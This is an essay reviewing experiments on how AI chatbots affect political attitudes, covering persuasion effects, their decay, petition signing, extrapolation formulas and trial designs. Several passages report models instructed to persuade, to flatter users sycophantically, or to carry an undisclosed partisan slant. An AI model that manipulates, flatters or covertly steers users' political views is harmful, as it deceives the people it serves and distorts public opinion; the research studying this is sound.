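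In the longest follow-up, 2,782 of the people who had argued with either AI or human persuaders rated the same issues again five to ten months later. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, 12.9 points would fall to about 0.1 after five months. Instead, 1.9 points remained, which suggests that most of the fading happens early and a small part of the effect lasts much longer. This is tentative because the one-month and later figures come from studies of different models and issues. Even a small lasting effect matters for mass use, because it could add up if people have many such conversations.

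Conversations can also change how sure people are of their views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a trial with 1,968 participants, researchers told GPT-4 to either strengthen or weaken people's existing views, and compared both with a non-political conversation. GPT-4 made participants less confident for up to 21 days, but the trial found no evidence that it could make them more confident. If this holds for other models, a chatbot that agrees with its users may harden their opinions less than many people fear.

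### Assistants in ordinary use

To study ordinary use, researchers leave an assistant on its default settings and compare it with something else the person might have read.

In the main UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Each person's other two topics served as a further comparison. Research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by 0.26 on the scale of the statistical model. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine added only 0.02 to this effect, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

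The estimated difference is small, but it does not prove that the two tools are equivalent. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond both ends of that range. People could have learned anywhere from about a third less to about half more from chatbots than from search engines.

Participants who did research, whether with a chatbot or a search engine, also came to agree more with progressive statements relative to conservative ones. The estimated shift was 0.23. The difference between chatbots and search was again 0.02, so chatbots had no detectable effect on attitudes compared with search. If the researchers had compared chatbot users only with people who did no research, they could have reported that chatbots move Britons to the left.

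A second UK trial, with 1,711 people, compared the default GPT-4o with versions told to be persuasive or sycophantic. It found no difference in how well people distinguished true statements from false ones. This measure could easily miss persuasion, so the result may not contradict the large effects in the persuasion trials. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects on different people would largely cancel out. The sycophantic version supported whatever each user already thought, which could also push people in opposite directions.

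Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, did find an effect of default AI text. They had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike and student protests in 1968, using summaries from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. All of the GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57 on related issues, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write from a liberal viewpoint, the difference doubled to 0.28. Summaries written from a conservative viewpoint moved readers the other way by 0.13 standard deviations.

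Wikipedia is a realistic alternative to an AI summary, so this is a good test of whether switching sources matters. But if the four groups were of equal size, each had about 480 people, and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was about 0.18 standard deviations. Studies that find effects below that threshold tend to overestimate them. The default summaries also had no statistically significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Participants read the summaries without asking any questions, and the researchers chose little-known events. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Karell would have expected no effect for an event as familiar as the September 11 attacks.

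Results for GPT-4o vary greatly with its instructions and the comparison group:

| What GPT-4o did | Comparison group | Difference in opinion or belief | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for one side in conversation | No persuasive conversation | About 9% of the scale | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Argued for one side in conversation | Read a short argument by GPT-4o | About 3% of the scale | Hackenburg and colleagues |
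| Wrote a default history summary | Read Wikipedia | 2.5% of the scale | Shu and colleagues |
| Helped with research on default settings | Used a search engine | None detected | Luettgau and colleagues |

The topics and questions differ between rows, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Even so, applying the first figure to everyday use would probably overstate the effect several times over.

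### Assistants with an unannounced slant

A company could give its assistant a political bias without telling users. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested the effect of such a bias on about 300 Democrats and Republicans. Participants discussed two obscure political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which kind they had. Most began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine.

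On a topic that conservatives usually support, both Democrats and Republicans were less supportive after talking to the liberal model than after talking to the neutral one. On a topic that liberals usually support, the conservative model reduced support in both parties, but the liberal model had no additional effect. The neutral model had already moved people towards the liberal position, leaving the liberal model little room to move them further. Comparing the two models therefore did not measure the influence they shared.

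Participants also played the role of a mayor dividing spare money among four public services, and got feedback from the model on their first attempt. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. About half the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget.

Roughly two-thirds of the people who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and the researchers found no sign that recognising the bias protected them. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate protective effect.

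### Comparing AI conversations with public deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging whether an assistant's effect on opinions is welcome by comparing it with the effect of a deliberative poll. A random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that such a poll is a fair way to change minds.

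In one experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six popular models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. Across 65 proposals, the policy group's opinions tended to shift in the same direction as opinions had in the deliberative polls. The travel group's opinions showed no such pattern, so the policy discussions probably caused the shifts.

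This is encouraging evidence about the direction in which chatbots shift beliefs, but people can reach the same conclusion for good or bad reasons. Half the topics also concerned how chatbots should behave, and a chatbot is a questionable source of advice on that subject.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the deliberative polls but was essentially unchanged after the AI conversations. The spread of opinion among all participants grew slightly after the AI conversations, though not by significantly more than in the travel group. One possible reason deliberation and AI conversations had different effects is that people in a deliberative poll have to listen to fellow citizens who disagree with them, whereas someone alone with an assistant can steer the conversation.

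### Whether a change of attitude leads to action

People may change their minds without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two studies with 14,779 participants in total, people who talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had a neutral AI conversation.

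The models and instructions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second study, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures. The researchers suggest that persuading opponents and mobilising supporters are different tasks. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who did.

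The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5, by a standard calculation. All eight strategies also worked fairly well, raising signatures by 16.2 to 23.7 points, which leaves little variation for attitudes to predict. The safest conclusion is that researchers who care about behaviour should measure it, because they cannot infer it from a change in attitudes.

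The comparison with human persuaders included a similar test with donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Signing a petition or giving up to £1 also takes little money or effort and happens right after the conversation, whereas voting may come weeks later and requires going to a polling station.

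In the US election trial, talking to a model that favoured their own candidate, rather than one that favoured the rival, made Harris and Trump supporters about 2 points more likely to say they would vote. This result reflects intention, not actual turnout, and many participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%.

### Whether the results apply outside a survey

Researchers pay participants, so even people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot have a reason to read its arguments. In the *Science* study, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. This shows that people will continue a conversation of this kind, but not that they would start one outside a study.

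Chen and colleagues' video moved support for a policy by 13.5 points in a survey, whereas political advertising normally shifts vote choices by less than one point. Opinions on a policy are easier to change than votes, but the gap also suggests how important attention is, since people at home can ignore an advertisement. They could ignore a campaign's chatbot too. Attention is less of an obstacle in ordinary use, where people come to an assistant with questions.

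Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Those in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). But several results are hard to explain this way. People trying to please the researchers should have changed their answers as much after debating a human as after debating an AI model, and as much when a truthful model promoted a conspiracy theory as when an unrestricted one did. They would also have had little reason to keep giving those answers ten months later.

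Knowing the purpose may even make people harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct mistaken beliefs about economic policy. Participants' beliefs shifted 28% less when they were told beforehand that the model was biased against their party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning before the conversation offers some protection. An assistant that people think is neutral could therefore persuade them more than one that states its aim.

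Most trials also give people only one conversation on each issue. In ordinary use, someone might return to the subject every week and hear the opposite view from a friend in between. A second conversation may add little if the assistant repeats its arguments, or a great deal if the user has come to trust it. The follow-ups measure how much of one conversation's effect lasts, but measuring the effect of repeated conversations requires trials in which people keep using an assistant for weeks.

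## Estimating a population's shift from the effect of one conversation

Trials that follow people through weeks of everyday use are slow and expensive, so most claims about AI assistants and public opinion start with the effect of one conversation and scale it up. The argument usually has this form:

1. Many people use AI assistants.
2. A conversation with an assistant changes what the user thinks.
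3. The change lasts.
4. The changes mostly point in the same direction, so they add up.
5. Nothing else offsets them.
6. Therefore, assistants shift public opinion.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, but each is true only to some degree, so we have to multiply the effect measured in the trial by a fraction for each one. If the change reaches a tenth of the public and keeps a fifth of its size, the average change across the whole public is one-fiftieth of the change in the trial.

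### A formula and a worked example

The simplest version of the calculation is:

shift in public opinion ≈ share reached × effect per exposure × fraction lasting

The share reached is the proportion of the public who discuss the issue with an assistant. The effect per exposure is the average change immediately after one conversation, and the fraction lasting is how much of that change remains on the day that matters, such as polling day. The formula has no term for direction or for opposing influences, so anyone who uses it assumes that all conversations shift beliefs in the same direction and that no other influence counteracts them.

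Suppose that half the public uses assistants, 20% of those users discuss a proposed carbon tax with one, each conversation raises support by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and 20% of the increase lasts until a referendum:

0.5 × 0.2 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.06

Average support rises by 0.06 points. These inputs are invented but not far from real figures. About half of US adults use chatbots. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris model. In follow-up surveys, about 40% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month and about 15% after five to ten months. The assumed share of people reached may be too high, because only 8% of US adults told Pew in October that they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections.

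An ordinary poll could not detect this shift of 0.06 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way, roughly thirty times the shift. A researcher comparing a poll taken before the shift with one taken after would need nearly four million respondents in each to detect it reliably.

A shift this small could still matter in a close election. If the 3 points were percentage points of vote choice, 0.06% of an electorate of 100 million would be 60,000 people. If they all switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.12 points, about half of Trump's margin in Michigan in 2016.

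The result also depends heavily on how many conversations people have and whether those conversations push the same way:

| What changes in the example | Shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one conversation each, all pushing the same way | 0.06 |
| 60% of conversations push one way and 40% the other | 0.012 |
| Twelve conversations each, and every one adds as much as the first | 0.72 |
| Twelve conversations each, and every one adds half as much as the one before | 0.12 |
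| Twelve conversations each, all adding fully, but split 60–40 in direction | 0.144 |

The largest estimate is sixty times the smallest, even though the number of users and the effect of a first conversation are the same in every case. The 60–40 split might arise if rival assistants lean different ways. If every popular model leaned the same way, the shift would be five times as large. Detecting even the 0.72-point shift would take two polls of about 27,000 respondents each.

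### Small effects and large audiences

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Audience size therefore usually determines which message has the greater total effect. On this view, a slight bias in an assistant with a billion users is a bigger concern than a highly persuasive propagandist with a thousand readers.

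Political scientists who study campaigns tend to expect very little from mass persuasion. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments and described the persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections as minimal. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites that review as a reason to discount the findings of survey experiments. Outside a survey, voters ignore most messages and hear from both sides.

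The two views are compatible. The essay ranks messages against each other, and the top-ranked message may still have a tiny effect on the average person. A field experiment that finds a minimal effect usually can't distinguish zero from 0.06 points. The practical disagreement is whether the effect per exposure is small or practically nil, which matters because an effect of zero produces no shift, however large the audience.

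### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand made this kind of estimate for COVID-19 vaccines. They first measured how 130 headlines affected people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used human ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links from the first three months of 2021. Finally, they combined each prediction with Facebook's count of how many users had seen the link.

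VaccineNation describes the two experiments. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing a single piece lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the other, 10,122 Americans saw headlines from 90 widely shared articles. The only feature that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality site made no significant difference.

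Links flagged by fact-checkers were more harmful per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. One mainstream headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, received 54.9 million. The researchers estimated that vaccine-sceptical links together lowered vaccination intentions by 2.3 percentage points per US Facebook user. Flagged links accounted for only about 0.05 points of this, and unflagged ones for 46 times as much.

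This is good evidence that audience size can outweigh persuasiveness. The total of 2.3 points is less certain. There were nearly 12 views of vaccine links for every US user, and adding up their effects assumes that a tenth alarming headline has about as much effect as the first. Participants also reported their intentions right after researchers showed them a headline, whereas a Facebook "view" may be a post that someone scrolled past. On the other hand, the data covered only links, so the estimate omits videos, photos and text posts. Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, notes that more than 90% of people browsing social media read nothing beyond the headline, which makes testing headlines alone reasonable.

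The researchers also estimated that about 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if nobody had seen this content. Since 2.3% of Facebook's 233 million US users is about 5.4 million people, the 3 million estimate implies that a little over half of the changed intentions led to changed decisions. MIT Sloan calls the analysis exploratory.

Rand and Allen's method could apply to other outcomes, such as political polarisation, and an AI company could use it on its own assistant. The company would need a sample of real answers, an experiment to measure their effects, and a count of how many people received each kind. The Facebook result suggests including accurate answers with a one-sided emphasis, because they may reach far more people than outright falsehoods do. But an assistant's answers vary with the user's wording and history, so predicting the effects of millions of different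 answers from a small sample would be harder than doing so for 13,206 fixed headlines.

### Getting voters to talk to a chatbot

A voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Survey experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part. Chen and colleagues measured both steps and estimated what it would cost a campaign to change one person's mind.

For the second step, they ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In the first, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. The second experiment used a newer Claude model, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and three different issues. The chatbot was again no more persuasive than the video.

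To measure the first step, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. When they offered $1 for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, fewer than one in a hundred, sent the chatbot two or more messages. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through the survey site Prolific.

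| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskippable YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta invitation offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper than video in this table because the calculation keeps 100% of the chatbot's effect but only 1% of the video's. That 1% was the lowest answer when Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would persist in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the highest was 60%. With the median answer, a video advertisement would persuade a voter for about $7, far less than any of the chatbot methods. The researchers acknowledge the difference in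 treatment, and they also found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. The figures are therefore better read as a scenario that favours chatbots than as a forecast.

A "persuaded voter" here is also someone who came to support a policy, which is easier than changing a vote.

The estimates of scale depend less on the comparison with video. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so persuading 5% of them would change only 5,500 minds. If a campaign showed the paid Meta invitation to 130 million adults and they responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have a proper conversation and 57,000, or 0.04% of those who saw the invitation, would change their minds. Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, but that this could change as more people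 use them.

Chatbot use has grown greatly since that study, and in a later experiment newer models were more persuasive than a campaign video. Ordinary use also requires no recruitment, because people come with their own questions. But the assistant they use has not been told to persuade them, and when Luettgau and colleagues compared such an assistant with a search engine, they detected no difference in their effects on attitudes. A campaign's chatbot has a large effect on the few people it reaches, while a general-purpose assistant reaches many people and probably affects each of them much less. The extrapolation argument fails if it multiplies the assistant's reach by the campaign chatbot's effect.

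Both numbers could be large if the maker of a popular assistant secretly instructed it to argue for one side. GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to persuade. If a tenth of the public discussed the issue with such an assistant and 40% of the effect lasted a month, average opinion would have moved by 0.36 points (0.1 × 9 × 0.4), six times the shift in the carbon tax example. This estimate is probably too high for a secret campaign, since most users would notice an assistant arguing so openly.

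### Whether the changes last and accumulate

The fraction of an effect that lasts can depend on how researchers score the answers. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the share of supporters rose by 13 percentage points, and 5 points of that increase (about 38%) remained after five weeks. For the same conversations, the effect on an index that averaged three questions about immigrants' college costs fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points, so 57% remained. The fraction could also differ for another issue or model.

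There is less evidence about repetition. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the effects of partisan news build up. The researchers surveyed 7,393 Americans about marijuana policy, 4,526 of whom were still taking part in the third round two weeks later. Some participants read a partisan article in one of the first two rounds, and others read one in both. This experiment and two others found that the effect of one short article or video could last up to a week. But the researchers concluded that detecting any build-up would require an unrealistic number of participants.

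Earlier studies that Baum and colleagues review suggest diminishing returns. In one, a second exposure to like-minded partisan news had some additional effect, but less than the first. In another, repetition added nothing. People may have met the argument before the study began, which would make their "first" exposure a later one. These findings make the third row of the table hard to defend as a default, because it assumes that twelve conversations have twelve times the effect of one.

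Evidence from outside experiments gives more support to the idea that effects accumulate. Baum and colleagues note that long-term studies of partisan media find changes in attitudes and votes that are hard to reconcile with the small effects of single exposures. Fox News, for example, changed votes in the towns that received it. An assistant can also offer new arguments rather than repeat itself. If it answers twelve different questions about a carbon tax, and each answer gives the user a new reason to support the tax, the effect of each additional answer may shrink more slowly than the effect of repeating a slogan.

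### Whether the changes point the same way

Audits have found that many models lean left on American political questions, which gives some reason to expect their effects to add up. But some models mirror the user's views instead. The formula would then miss shifts in opposite directions, which divide the public further but cancel out in the average.

The movements do not always cancel, however. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, opinions tended to move in the same directions as in deliberative polls, although nobody had told the models to persuade. The direction differed between proposals, so estimating a shift requires a separate figure for each issue.

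### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is substitution. As benmtappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, whether an assistant is harmful or beneficial depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose voters who ask an assistant about the carbon tax would otherwise have read an article that raised their support by 2.5 points. The assistant then adds 0.5 points rather than 3, and the population's shift in the example falls from 0.06 to 0.01 points.

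People also differ in how easily they change their minds, which matters if it affects who uses an assistant. The formula multiplies average reach by average effect, which is accurate only when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the tenth of the public who discuss the tax with an assistant already hold firm views and move by only 1 point, while everyone else would have moved by about 3.2. A trial on a random sample would correctly measure an average effect of 3 points, but the actual shift would be 0.02 points, a third of what the formula gives. If the people who ask are mostly undecided, the formula could underestimate the shift.

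Repeated messages may even move some people the other way. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Among those with an unfavourable view of scientific authority, repetition made the messages more tiring to read and lowered support for measures against climate change, but it raised support among those with a favourable view. Multiplying an average effect by the number of messages would give the wrong result for both groups.

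Users can increase the total shift by talking to non-users. If each person who changes their mind also moves two non-users by a tenth as much, the shift in the example grows by a fifth, to 0.072 points. But a sceptical friend may talk a user out of the new opinion, which would reduce the shift.

The fraction of the effect that lasts already reflects some competing messages, because participants in a trial go back to their usual news and friends before the follow-up. But it leaves out the responses of opponents, such as a campaign that notices assistants favouring its rival and might advertise more, complain publicly or build its own chatbot. A trial with a few thousand participants is too small to provoke any of these reactions, but a real shift in public opinion might provoke them.

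### When people's view of the source changes

The effect per exposure can vary for the same model. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) suggests that being in a scientific study may make an AI seem more neutral to participants, and that scepticism in the real world could weaken its influence. Two sets of trials in 2026 tested this by varying what people heard about the AI before they talked to it.

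In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with an AI model, some participants read that developers and others can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%. Telling participants which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference.

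The 48% is an average of percentage reductions across topics. On the raw scale, the warning reduced the change by about 2.1 points, which is about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without it. The two averages weight topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The warning clearly worked, but "roughly half" may overstate its effect on issues where the model is most persuasive.

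DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a more partisan message on 2,144 Americans who each held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The strongest version told participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources and showed OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. After the conversation, 22.1% of participants who saw this version completely reversed their view, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no message. Those who saw the strongest version also wrote more and argued back more.

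The accusation also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their political opinions again, so it could lower both the share of people reached and the effect per exposure. It slightly reduced their general trust in chatbots, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning had no significant effect on trust. This may be because the accusation was about a particular product favouring the other side, while the warning was about what any model could do.

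If a warning halved the effect of each conversation in the carbon tax example, the shift would fall from 0.06 to 0.03 points. That would be good if the assistant was misleading people, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, ChatGPT was correcting mistakes, and the accusation of bias left more of them uncorrected.

Distrust may also grow in only one party. Even among participants who saw no message, Republicans were more likely to consider ChatGPT biased against their party. Suppose an assistant would move everyone 3 points to the left, but Republicans come to distrust it and move 28% less. Republican users then move about 2.2 points and Democratic users move 3, so the same answers widen the gap between the two groups by about 0.8 points. Trust could instead rise if people find an assistant reliable in everyday matters and start to believe it on politics too. Both trials delivered their message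 immediately before a single conversation with a model instructed to persuade, so they did not measure how trust and influence would develop over months of ordinary use.

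## Randomising everyday use over weeks and months

Researchers could avoid most of these assumptions by randomly assigning how much people use an assistant, or which one they use. Participants would ask it whatever they like for weeks, and researchers would then survey their opinions. Social media researchers have run several trials of this kind. The completed multi-week trials of AI assistants have mostly measured wellbeing and personal relationships, so there is little direct evidence about whether assistants change opinions on public affairs.

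### Five designs

| Design | What researchers do at random | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Give some people an assistant they did not have | The effect of being able to use one |
| Withdrawal | Pay some users to stop | The effect of stopping |
| Encouragement | Prompt or reward some people for using one | The effect on people who use it only because of the prompt |
| Model version | Give users versions that behave differently | The effect of one behaviour compared with another |
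| Community | Do any of these to whole towns or schools | The effect on everyone, including non-users |

Access trials work best when a technology is new. Almost anyone who wants a chatbot can now use one for free, and people who have ignored them for years may also ignore one that a researcher offers. Researchers could give people a paid subscription, but this would mostly measure the effect of using a better assistant instead of a free one.

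Withdrawal trials can recruit people who already use assistants, and they provide a realistic comparison because people who stop will go back to their other sources. The difficulty is paying participants enough to stop. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated how much Americans would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40 and the mean was $124.50, so some people must want far more than the typical user. A researcher who offered $20 would recruit mainly people who care little about their chatbot, and whose opinions it has probably had the least chance to change.

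If people's answers before and after a trial have a correlation of 0.8, the trial needs about 2,300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations (SD). Paying 2,300 people $125 each to stop using AI assistants would cost nearly $290,000, and the keenest users would still refuse.

A company can randomly assign model versions to its users much more easily, because they keep using the same product. But comparing versions cannot reveal an effect that all the versions share.

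### The effect of assignment and the effect of use

Suppose researchers send weekly tips about using an assistant to a random half of a large sample. After some months, 40% of the people who got tips use an assistant, compared with 20% of the others, and average support for a policy is 0.5 points higher on a 100-point scale in the half that got tips. This difference is the effect of assignment, or the intention-to-treat effect. It averages over everyone who got the tips, including the 60% who don't use an assistant.

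The tips changed the behaviour of only 20 people in every 100. If those people account for the whole difference in opinion, the effect on each of them is five times as large:

effect on compliers = effect of assignment ÷ change in use = 0.5 ÷ (0.40 − 0.20) = 2.5 points

Compliers are people who use an assistant only if the researchers encourage them to. A government considering a campaign to promote assistants would want to know the 0.5. Someone who wants to know how using an assistant affects opinion would look at the 2.5, but that figure applies only to compliers. The trial provides no estimate for the 20% who would have used an assistant anyway, who may well be the heaviest users.

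The division is valid only if the tips affect opinion by getting people to use an assistant, and in no other way. A tip such as "ask it about the new housing policy" may make people think about housing even if they never open the app. If that alone raised support by 0.2 points, the true effect on compliers would be (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2, or 1.5 points. The calculation also assumes that the tips put nobody off using an assistant and that people in the two groups do not influence one another.

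Comparing the people who used the assistant with those who did not brings back the selection problem that randomisation was meant to remove. In the trial of BallotBot, a chatbot based on California's voter guide, people who opened it more often between two surveys scored higher on a quiz about the ballot measures. But they chose how often to open it, so the frequent users may already have been more interested in politics. Ash and colleagues rightly present this result as descriptive.

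Encouragement studies also need very large samples to detect small effects. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting the 0.5-point difference would take about 57,000 people per group, or about 20,000 with a good measure of their earlier opinions. If the encouragement led twice as many extra people to use an assistant, the study would need only a quarter as many participants.

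*The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, tested access and encouragement separately. Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone changed little, because it did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news. Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news. Those students kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and political attitudes changed substantially.

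If Chen and Yang had tested only access, readers might have concluded that uncensored news does not change minds, when most of the students were not reading it. A trial that gives people an AI assistant could mislead in the same way if they use it only for recipes and emails. Researchers could encourage them to ask about politics, but then the trial would no longer measure ordinary use. The best solution may be to run the trial both with and without this encouragement and record what people ask about.

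### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the trial had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had started on the chronological feed. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

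| Outcome | Effect of switching on, in SD | Effect of switching off, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

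Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on everything in the table except partisanship and hostility. For instance, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, than those who stayed on the chronological one. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on anything in the table.

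The switching-off comparison involved about 3,800 people, three times as many as the switching-on comparison, so a small sample does not explain its lack of an effect. Its results rule out a shift away from conservative attitudes of more than about 0.03 SD. The effect of switching on is less certain. Its 95% interval for all attitudes combined runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be as small as a third of the estimate.

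About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The effect on compliers was therefore close to the effect of assignment, unlike in the weekly tips example.

Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects partly because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. By the end of the trial, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would still see those posts.

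The people in the two comparisons also differed, which could explain part of the result. Users who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and were on average older and better educated. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality. They measured the effect of switching the algorithm on only in this minority, so it may have had a larger or smaller effect on typical users when they first used it.

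### Why removing a cause may not undo its effect

These results cast doubt on a common reading of Meta's trials during the 2020 US election. In one, academics working with the company gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones for three months. This changed how much political content people saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related Meta studies of reshared posts and like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

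The feed trial measured the effect of removing the algorithms for three months, after participants had used them for years. Many people took it as evidence that the algorithms had not influenced anyone's politics, but the effect of removing them could be zero even if their earlier effect was large.

Suppose a year of using an assistant raises someone's support for a carbon tax by 4 points, and support falls by 0.5 points when the person stops for a month. A withdrawal trial would correctly estimate the effect of stopping at 0.5 points, but this is only an eighth of the assistant's total effect. Former users still remember the arguments they read, and may still follow a newsletter the assistant recommended. To measure the full 4 points, researchers would have to compare people who started using the assistant with people who never did.

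People who stop using an assistant can also end up worse off than if they had never started. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found that people judged news items 21% better with an AI's help, but that their ability to detect misinformation without it fell by 15.3% over time. If relying on the AI caused that decline, people's beliefs in a withdrawal trial would become less accurate when they stopped using the assistant, and the trial would overstate the assistant's benefit.

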